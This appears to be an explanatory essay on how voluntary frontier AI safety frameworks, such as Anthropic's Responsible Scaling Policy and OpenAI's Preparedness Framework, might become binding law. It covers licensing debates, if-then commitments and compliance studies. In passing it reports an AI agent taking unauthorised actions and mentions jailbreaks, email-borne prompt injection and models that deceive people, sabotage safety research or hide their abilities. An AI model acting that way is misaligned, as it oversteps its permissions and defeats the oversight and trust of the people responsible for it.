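# How AI governance researchers propose to turn voluntary safety frameworks into binding law

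## Voluntary frameworks and the 2023 proposal for government standards

A frontier AI model is a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that set out how each company will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. No law required the first frameworks, and a company could rewrite its own at will. Researchers in AI governance, who study how governments and other institutions should steer the development of AI, have been asking who should set the safety rules for frontier models and what changes when a company's pledge becomes law.

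### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks rest on a promise that if tests show a model has a specified dangerous ability, the company will have specified protections in place before going further. Researchers call this an if-then commitment. One such ability, named in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), is significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

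METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of voluntary safety frameworks in 2023. The December 2025 version of its comparison of these frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), covers twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

| Element | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
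|---|---|
| Thresholds: levels of ability that would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft | 11 |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| Stated times for testing | 9 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
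| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |

Only eight of the twelve companies say when they would stop developing a model, and three set no capability threshold. All twelve allow for updates to their frameworks. This is sensible while the science of testing is young, but it also lets each company loosen a promise that becomes hard to keep. The frameworks also differ in purpose. Cohere and NVIDIA devote much of theirs to risks in particular domains, while most of the others concentrate on catastrophic risks.

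### From the White House to Seoul

The frameworks developed alongside two rounds of pledges to governments. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. They promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks, to guard unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market.

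The text of the voluntary commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), describes them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to follow them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies signed that September, and the White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

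In the White House commitments, companies promised to test their models but did not say what they would do if a test went badly. Anthropic tried to fill this gap with its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks.

The second round of pledges was meant to extend this practice to the rest of the industry. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the commitments set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to state in it which risks it would regard as intolerable. In the extreme case, according to the UK government's press release, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk. The signatories included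 Mistral of France, Naver of South Korea, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu of China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025.

### Four strengths of legal duty

A public pledge already carries a little legal weight. As lawyers noted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a company that breaks one could face action by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, for unfair or deceptive practices. But that threat reaches only as far as the company's own words, and a company that promised nothing would have nothing to answer for. A statute can go further, and it can do so at four strengths:

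- A publication duty obliges a company to publish a safety framework, whatever the content.
- An adherence duty obliges the company to do what it has said in its own published framework.
- An adequacy standard is a legal test, set outside the company, of whether its safety measures are good enough.
- Licensing forbids a company to train or release a model without a regulator's permission.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help users with biological weapons. Under a publication duty, the company breaks the law only if it fails to publish the framework. Under an adherence duty, it also breaks the law if it skips the test, though it could lawfully have promised a weaker test or none. Under an adequacy standard, a regulator or court can find the test too weak even if the company ran it exactly as promised. Under licensing, the company can't release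 the model until it has satisfied the regulator.

If the law only requires a company to publish a safety framework and adhere to it, the company still writes the rules. The passage of California's Senate Bill 53 that METR quotes takes this approach, requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Under an adequacy standard or a licence, someone other than the company writes the rules.

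### The case for standards set by government

In July 2023, the month of the White House commitments and two months before the first RSP, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and much-discussed argument that governments would have to ensure that safety standards exist and that companies meet them. The paper, revised that November, has twenty-four authors, including Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Eight list an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm. According to a note on the first page, authorship "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper" by the individual or the employer.

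Anderljung and colleagues start from three difficulties that they think set frontier models apart from most other software. One is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or unscrambling words, have sometimes jumped. Some researchers had already argued that these jumps were an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues reply that the outcomes that matter are often all-or-nothing, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody can be sure in advance which smoother measure would give warning of a jump. New abilities can also emerge after release, when users train a model further on new data, connect it to tools, or tell it to reason step by step.

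Preventing misuse of released models is also hard. Users get around built-in refusals with carefully worded prompts, and attackers can make an AI assistant carry out instructions hidden in an email. Harmful requests often look the same as legitimate ones, because a model that can write persuasive copy for a company newsletter can also write it for a propaganda campaign.

Capabilities can also spread quickly. In 2023 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMa model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Outside researchers took about two years to reproduce and release AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. The paper concedes that such cases may not be typical, and that some of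 the spreading did good.

If these claims are right, rules about how hospitals or police forces use AI will miss part of the danger, because the inspectors who enforce them can't reach a criminal using a stolen model. The 2023 proposal therefore calls for regulating a model's whole life, including its development, through three building blocks.

The first block is a process for setting standards that would involve AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives, possibly coordinated by government. The second is visibility, under which developers would register and report on their most advanced work, auditors would check them, and the law would protect whistleblowers. The last is a way to make companies comply. The proposed options range from voluntary certificates to a supervisory authority that could demand information, inspect sites, publicly name offenders,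 fine them and, in egregious cases, shut them out of the market. In the terms used above, such an authority would enforce an adequacy standard with penalties after the fact.

Licensing is the strictest option in the 2023 proposal. A licence to release a model would resemble the approval that a drug company needs before it sells a medicine. The proposal also considers requiring a licence to develop a model, because thieves can steal a model before release; companies use and test models internally, which blurs the line between development and deployment; and some models may never be meant for wide release. It cites as precedents the special certificates for experimental aircraft and the US rules for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Critics tended to overlook the conditions attached to licensing. The proposal recommends it only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence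 of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and warns that it could be excessive for the systems of 2023.

The 2023 proposal describes industry self-regulation as "an important first step". Companies try out safety practices, the good ones become best practice and then formal standards, and the standards can later become legal requirements. European product safety law has worked in a similar way since the 1980s, with regulations that rely on technical standards for the detail. But the proposal also says that "self-regulation alone will likely be insufficient for frontier AI models".

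The paper gives three reasons for that judgement in different places. Developers can harm the public without bearing the consequences themselves. Standards help only if companies comply with them, and a voluntary scheme cannot fine companies or bar them from the market. Regulators also knew little about what went on inside the companies. These reasons draw on how other industries behave. The paper cites no case of an AI company breaking a safety pledge, and in the summer of 2023 there was hardly any record to examine, so its judgement is best read as a forecast.

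As for what companies would actually have to do, the authors suggest four standards to begin with:

- Assess the risks of each model, testing both for dangerous abilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its developer or user intends.
- Have outside experts examine the model, with enough access, time and money to do it properly.
- Decide on release by a standard protocol that ties the terms of release to the assessed risk.
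- Keep watch after release, for instance by repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment every three months.

The release protocol has four grades. A chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions about biology needs no extra restriction. An assistant that reads and synthesises the scientific literature as well as a person can, but produces no new insights, is a more uncertain case, and its developer would monitor it especially closely for perhaps a year. One that helps to create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, could be released only with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. One that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be released, and its developer should consider deleting it.

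Anthropic's RSP would soon tie safeguards to capabilities in much the same way, except that the company set the thresholds itself. The 2023 proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed at least somewhat that leading AI developers should carry out risk assessments and test for dangerous capabilities before release. That agreement leaves open who should enforce these practices, and against whom.

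### Which models the rules would cover

The 2023 proposal defines frontier models by what they *could* do, since many of the precautions have to come before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. It acknowledges that this definition is too vague for a statute. The definition is also awkwardly circular, because a regulator must form some view of a model's dangers to decide whether the rules that require studying those dangers apply.

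As a workable substitute, the 2023 proposal discusses a threshold of computing power, with 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training) as the example. That was perhaps more than any developer had used by 2023, and would have cost about $100 million or more. The threshold is simple and objective, a company can tell before training whether a model will cross it, and a developer that can afford to cross it can probably afford the cost of compliance. But training methods improve, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year, and dangerous models could begin to fall below the threshold. The proposal raises the option of lowering the threshold over time but makes no definite recommendation.

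The same problem of defining "frontier" came up at workshops held in summer 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and the Center for a New American Security. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, who wrote up their own conclusions from the meetings, distinguish models at or beyond the current cutting edge from models above a certain level of risk, which is how *Frontier AI Regulation* uses the word. The risk-based definition fits the purpose of the rules, but over time it would cover models far behind the state of the art. It also leaves open what to do about narrow systems that might be dangerous too, such as a more advanced AlphaFold. Toner and Fist prefer to define the frontier by the cutting edge. Fist also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which notes that some of its twenty-four authors favoured this alternative.

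Toner and Fist are also warier of relying on computing thresholds alone. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and some customers respond by splitting large payments into small ones. Developers facing strict rules above a fixed line would have a similar reason to count their computing power in ways that keep them below it. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that putting a term like "dangerous capabilities" into practice is neither self-evident nor value-neutral, and may sometimes be technically infeasible.

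### Licensing and the concentration of power

Licensing drew most of the criticism, some of it before the paper was published. In June 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued that malicious developers would not apply for a licence, so a government would have to monitor data centres to catch them, and this monitoring would have to become more intrusive as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and they put the cost of Falcon, then one of the best open language models, at under a million dollars. They argued that licensing would gain a few years at most, and that in the meantime it would concentrate control in a handful of companies and make other risks worse. A single flaw could expose thousands of applications built on the same model,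 and a few firms would decide what chatbots may say to everyone.

Kapoor and Narayanan see the evidence about how fast capabilities spread as proof that control will fail. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, treats much the same evidence as a reason to act before a dangerous model gets out. The paper concedes that if millions of people could one day build such models, governments might do better to regulate use and strengthen society's defences. The two sides still disagree about how much a few years of delay would be worth, which depends on whether anyone uses the time to prepare.

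Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, pressed the point about power much harder in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He had read the paper before publication, and his essay began as a critical review of it. He argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a narrow, supervised service. The few people with full access then hold far more power than everyone else, and the gap widens as AI becomes more capable. Others will try to close it through theft, bribery or taking jobs at the right company or agency. He thinks a licensing board would make this worse by shutting out newcomers and opening "an extremely strong path to regulatory capture", the process by which an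 industry comes to control its own regulator. He would regulate risky applications, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and leave development open.

The suspicion of self-interest had some basis. Howard pointed to the authors' ties to OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently urged lawmakers in Washington to create an agency that would license the most capable AI projects and could revoke their licences. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes his proposal.

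Howard's weaker claim is that developing a model cannot do harm, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That is true while the model stays secure, but if thieves copy it, the liability law he relies on may not reach the people who use it. A rule about security during development would then have been the last chance to prevent the harm.

Howard's worry about concentration is harder to dismiss. The paper acknowledges that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and that governments might abuse the power to block a model. To guard against capture, it suggests waiting periods before officials may move between regulator and industry, rotation of posts, independent expertise, and early advice from academics and civil society. To limit market dominance, it proposes that authorities be able to step in, along with public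 support for wide access to low-risk systems. On innovation, it tentatively suggests that a regime aimed at a few very expensive models could even help smaller firms, which could build on those models with more confidence. It also proposes subsidies for small developers and a clear exemption below the computing threshold. These measures are sensible, but each gets only a few lines, and none directly addresses Howard's central point about the gap between people who hold the full model and people who may only query it. Someone who fears concentrated private power more than misuse could accept every factual claim in the paper and still reject licensing.

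People sympathetic to the project raised a more practical objection. *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell's 2024 study of whether the US system for approving drugs could work for AI, found that approval regulation fits frontier models poorly if governments apply it in a simple way, partly because it is hard to say what the regulated product is. Toner and Fist thought that licences and compulsory safety tests were premature, since no agreed set of tests existed and the agencies lacked the staff to judge the results. Anderljung and colleagues had themselves warned that premature rules could lock in poor methods. Toner and Fist thought that a registry through which developers report on their largest models was ready to build. For safety testing, they proposed that governments first oblige developers to report the tests they already run, then turn those tests into specific legal requirements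 as the methods mature. They pointed to responsible scaling policies as an early sketch of how that might work.

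## Holden Karnofsky's case for pledges as a trial run for regulation

Holden Karnofsky worked out in detail how voluntary policies might turn into legal requirements, an idea Toner and Fist had only sketched. In 2023 he had collaborated with METR on the first proposals for responsible scaling policies, and in September 2024 he published *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He proposed that companies make pledges and find out which ones they could keep, so that governments could later write those into law. In February 2026, by then an Anthropic employee, he led the revision that removed the best-known pledge of this kind.

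### One pledge, worked through

Karnofsky explains if-then commitments through a single example, which he wrote himself to keep it free of the commercial and legal considerations that shape company policies. The example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to cause mass harm. If such a model were widely available, it would give anyone access to that expertise.

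The "if" part is a tripwire capability, an ability that triggers extra protections. In the example, a model has reached the tripwire if it could advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky describes the person as probably having a college education but no deep relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. He adds that a substantial chance might mean anything above 10%, but leaves open how much damage would count as catastrophic.

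The "then" part requires two protections. The company may release the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and it must store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. Both are needed because users can "jailbreak" a model, or write prompts that get around its refusals, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot provide both protections should not release the model or even store it. In practice, Karnofsky says, this probably means pausing development once tests show that the tripwire is close. He treats the question of publishing such a model's weights as unsettled because open models also bring large benefits, though the two requirements would seem to rule it out.

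Knowing when a model has reached the tripwire is hard. Ideally, researchers would compare how many non-experts could make a weapon with the model and how many could with only search engines and textbooks, but that experiment is too dangerous to run. Safer versions with harmless substitutes are slow and expensive, so most developers relied on simple tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. These are easier than the real task, so if a model does badly on them, the developer can argue that it is far from the tripwire. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it, because a model that can answer questions may still be unable to guide somebody through months of practical work. Karnofsky proposed a buffer, in which the protections would start when tests suggested that the tripwire was near, before anyone had shown that the model had reached it.

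### Why he started with voluntary pledges

Part of the format's appeal was political, because people could accept the example without agreeing on when dangerous models would arrive. Those who expected such models within a year or two could accept it because it would soon force companies to act, and those who thought they were decades away could accept it because it would require little more than some testing.

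Karnofsky also favored pledges because nobody in 2024 knew which tests were informative or what it took to secure a model's weights, and he thought companies could find out faster by trying than regulators could by deliberating. A company that had made a pledge would also know what to prepare for. If it expected a model to reach the tripwire in a given year, it could work backwards and hire the security staff in time.

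Karnofsky offered an illustrative timeline. Over the next one to two years, more companies, and perhaps governments and civil society groups, would publish commitments, while the early adopters learned what worked. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow. Policymakers could then base regulation on the commitments that had proved practical, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", or around autumn 2026.

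Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also expected each level of capability to become cheaper over time, which would bring in developers who had promised nothing. If dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be ready. He thought governments could encourage companies to write their own commitments, but that it was probably too early to prescribe particular ones. In the long run, he wanted regulators to hold developers to stricter rules than the developers would choose for themselves, and he saw the pledges as preparation for a legal adequacy standard.

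### The escape clause

A company that keeps a demanding pledge while its rivals make none may fall behind, leaving less careful developers in front. To address this, Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that lets a company relax its pledge if rivals don't keep to similar ones. His sample version would release a company from its commitments if a developer outside the scheme was close to building a more capable model.

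Under METR's original wording, which Karnofsky (2026) quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a company could use the clause only after exhausting other ways of reducing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

Anthropic's own clause grew broader. As Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. Under the second version, Anthropic might lower its protections if a rival passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

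Such a clause lets a company sign a pledge without fear of ruin. But it also makes the pledge weakest when competition is most intense, which is when the public needs it most. A law binding every developer would remove competition as an excuse, at least in the country that passed it.

### What changed in version 3.0

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for a new Responsible Scaling Policy the next month. His account of the resulting policy is unusually candid, but he is defending his own work and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

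Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions had matched levels of capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and had committed Anthropic to pause if a model reached a capability level before the matching protections were ready. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Anthropic still promises, on its own, to keep its ASL-3 protections, which guard against help with chemical and biological weapons and against theft of the weights by most attackers. Version 3.0 presents stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations but does not promise to follow them alone.

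Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now starts with weaker protections and will strengthen them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas its old policy started with strong future protections that it could weaken if rivals lagged. In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals it hopes to meet, and Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally.

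To explain the change, Karnofsky goes back to what he had wanted from such policies in 2023:

- Companies would work urgently on protections, because falling short of a public standard would be embarrassing.
- Governments would be able to draw on practices that companies had already tried.
- Companies, researchers and officials would come closer to agreement about how dangerous AI models were and what would make them safer.

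A voluntary pause, he says, was never a core aim.

Karnofsky reports that the RSP partly succeeded in creating urgency. He believes it led Anthropic to build much stronger defences against jailbreaks than it otherwise would have, at least for weapons-related requests. The work involved many departments, and a public commitment gave busy people a reason to cooperate. The RSP's higher levels had the opposite effect. People at the company generally understood these levels to require protection against hackers backed by foreign states, and Anthropic's leaders thought a model could well reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without a pause that might last years. Staff knew that declaring that a model had reached those levels could badly damage the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable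 calls, but he wished the pressure weren't there.

In general, the more a company stands to lose under the "then" part of an if-then commitment, the more reason it has to misjudge whether the "if" condition has been met. A law with the same structure would create the same incentive if the company still ran and interpreted its own tests.

### What the law took from the pledges

Karnofsky had hoped that if political will was strong, governments would treat company practices as a "floor" and build on them. If it was weak, those practices might be the best available. By February 2026, he had concluded that lawmakers had adopted the general idea of having a policy, and that this idea made up a substantial part of the most promising laws that had passed or come close to passing. But he saw nothing close to a law that required specific, ambitious protections, or a pause under stated conditions.

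In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether companies can adopt a safety practice without slowing the industry, so they find it much easier to require what companies already do than what nobody does yet. He thinks this may change if the politics change. For now, he wants companies to adopt more protections that do not slow them down, so that legislators can then make them compulsory.

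This plan is more modest than the one from 2024. If lawmakers mostly copy existing practice, company behaviour acts more as an upper limit on regulation than as a minimum. The new plan could still produce a steady run of affordable rules, but it offers no obvious route to the expensive ones that companies are least likely to adopt first, such as security against foreign intelligence services. Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave the matter to the companies, and he kept the industry-wide recommendations in the RSP partly so that a fuller proposal would be ready if the political mood changed. Under that proposal, which resembles drug approval, each developer would have to make the case that its model's risks are low.

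The old plan also depended on a moment of alarm, when a company would cross a danger line, either pause or invoke its escape clause, and so shock governments into acting. Karnofsky now thinks that no such line exists. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite considerable effort, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this gap the "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. He argues that a company that paused there would look deluded to policymakers and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

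The problem arises because the tests in the 2024 essay could show that a model was far from the tripwire but could rarely show that it had reached it. This is a good reason not to count on one company's pause to raise the alarm, but a much weaker argument against regulation, because a regulator who puts the burden of proof on the developer needs no evidence of danger. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer would have failed to meet that burden. The obstacle is a lack of political support for such a rule, and Karnofsky admits that he overestimated how much there would be.

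### The dispute over a broken promise

Many readers thought that Anthropic had broken its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, replied to Karnofsky there that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He also cited an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Habryka accepted that the text had always allowed revisions but still called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise".

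He thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, however, and calls it "obviously unworkable". But he says the company should answer for the broken promise (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, largely agrees. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old rules, and expects other companies and governments to trust such promises less.

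Karnofsky has been fairly consistent, and Habryka agrees. In his 2024 essay, Karnofsky included an escape clause and said plainly that the plan depended on regulation. But he opened the essay by defining an if-then commitment as a promise to delay "if needed", without mentioning rivals. He concedes that it was easy to read Anthropic's policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

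Hubinger made the most damaging remark for the original strategy while defending his earlier statements. He wrote in the same thread that the case for RSPs had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which was "now extremely unlikely to happen". He said that people should therefore give that case less weight, and that version 3.0 relied on transparency instead. He almost certainly did not mean all regulation, since California already required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. If he meant rules that demand particular protections or a pause, his judgement matches Karnofsky's.

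Habryka concluded more broadly that "if-then commitments are dead." He thinks AI safety researchers spent years on tests and conditional pledges when they should have pressed for direct limits, for instance on the computing power a company may use to train a model. His claim that no company signed up is too strong, since eight published frameworks state conditions for halting development. The political weakness he cites is also at least as strong an objection to his alternative, because legislators who would not require a pause under specified conditions were unlikely to impose limits straight away.

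### GovAI's mixed assessment

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favorably after studying it closely. They worry most that without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic will draw less scrutiny if it acknowledges high risk in a Risk Report and justifies going ahead. They also fear that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything in return. Independent review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic will largely be evaluating itself.

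However, they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. If it wouldn't, they prefer that the company admit this rather than keep a promise it did not mean to honour. They add that under the old policy, Anthropic would have been tempted to invoke the escape clause and argue that its own contribution to the danger was small, even if it wasn't. They also welcome the reports on internal models, which no other leading company publishes in a structured way.

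Williams and Freund are most insistent about regulation. Anthropic justifies the change by saying that it can't be careful unless its competitors are too. If that is true, only rules that bind all its competitors will solve the problem, so the company should campaign for such rules more vigorously than before. Williams and Freund saw some campaigning in early 2026, but less than Anthropic's reasoning required.

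### The six-week delay

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow development "by a significant amount" because of a policy like the RSP. Some evidence against this appeared within months. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause.

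Then, on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that no incident had prompted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

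Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and for a company in that position it is a real sacrifice. The effect on the technology looks far smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its other research, so progress continued.

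Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's measures, an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days.

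The delay is therefore mostly consistent with Karnofsky's prediction. Anthropic, a leading company, slowed down on its own and at some sacrifice, which is more than many critics of version 3.0 expected. But no published tripwire required it to. By Amodei's account, the company had recently decided that its next model needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. Outsiders cannot tell from this what the standard is or when Anthropic will have met it. One reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had merely reached a natural gap between training runs. The delay fits what Mowshowitz had written in April, that he had more hope of a company taking a stand in the present than of one keeping a promise to do so later.

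Amodei also partly met Williams and Freund's demand for stronger advocacy. His essay outlines federal legislation that would include compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and he called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match. This is an if-then commitment enforced by the government, much as Karnofsky had imagined in 2024. Lifland agrees that governments should have the power to block models, but he doubts that officials could avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Officials would face the same grey zone that Karnofsky found inside Anthropic. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, which would not require anyone to prove how dangerous a particular model is.

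## GovAI and RAND proposals for making pledges enforceable

A government can enforce a safety pledge only if someone can tell whether the company has kept it. This is currently hard because many pledges are vague and most of the evidence stays inside the companies. Researchers at GovAI and at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, have proposed ways to make pledges easier to check and harder to evade.

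### Whether companies kept their pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024, when Apple joined. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every question, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

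The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

These scores measure disclosure, which is only a rough guide to what companies do. A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Other scores are too high, such as the 92% average for marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies whose models produce neither got full marks. The study shows that nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, a determined outsider could confirm only about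 half of what companies had promised, but it doesn't show that they broke the rest of their promises.

Safety frameworks are also hard to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18%, and the highest score, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would reach 54%. The criteria are demanding and follow an earlier proposal that one of the researchers co-wrote, so the totals matter less than the reasons for them. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues rated only what the documents promise, but their findings help explain why companies'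 conduct is so hard to judge, since nobody can show that a company broke a promise to consider something.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, and there are no standardised external audits.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics interpreted one of the company's pledges differently. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this coding model was the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

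*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework requires at that level. These safeguards are meant to protect against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. By then, California law required OpenAI to follow its own framework.

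OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

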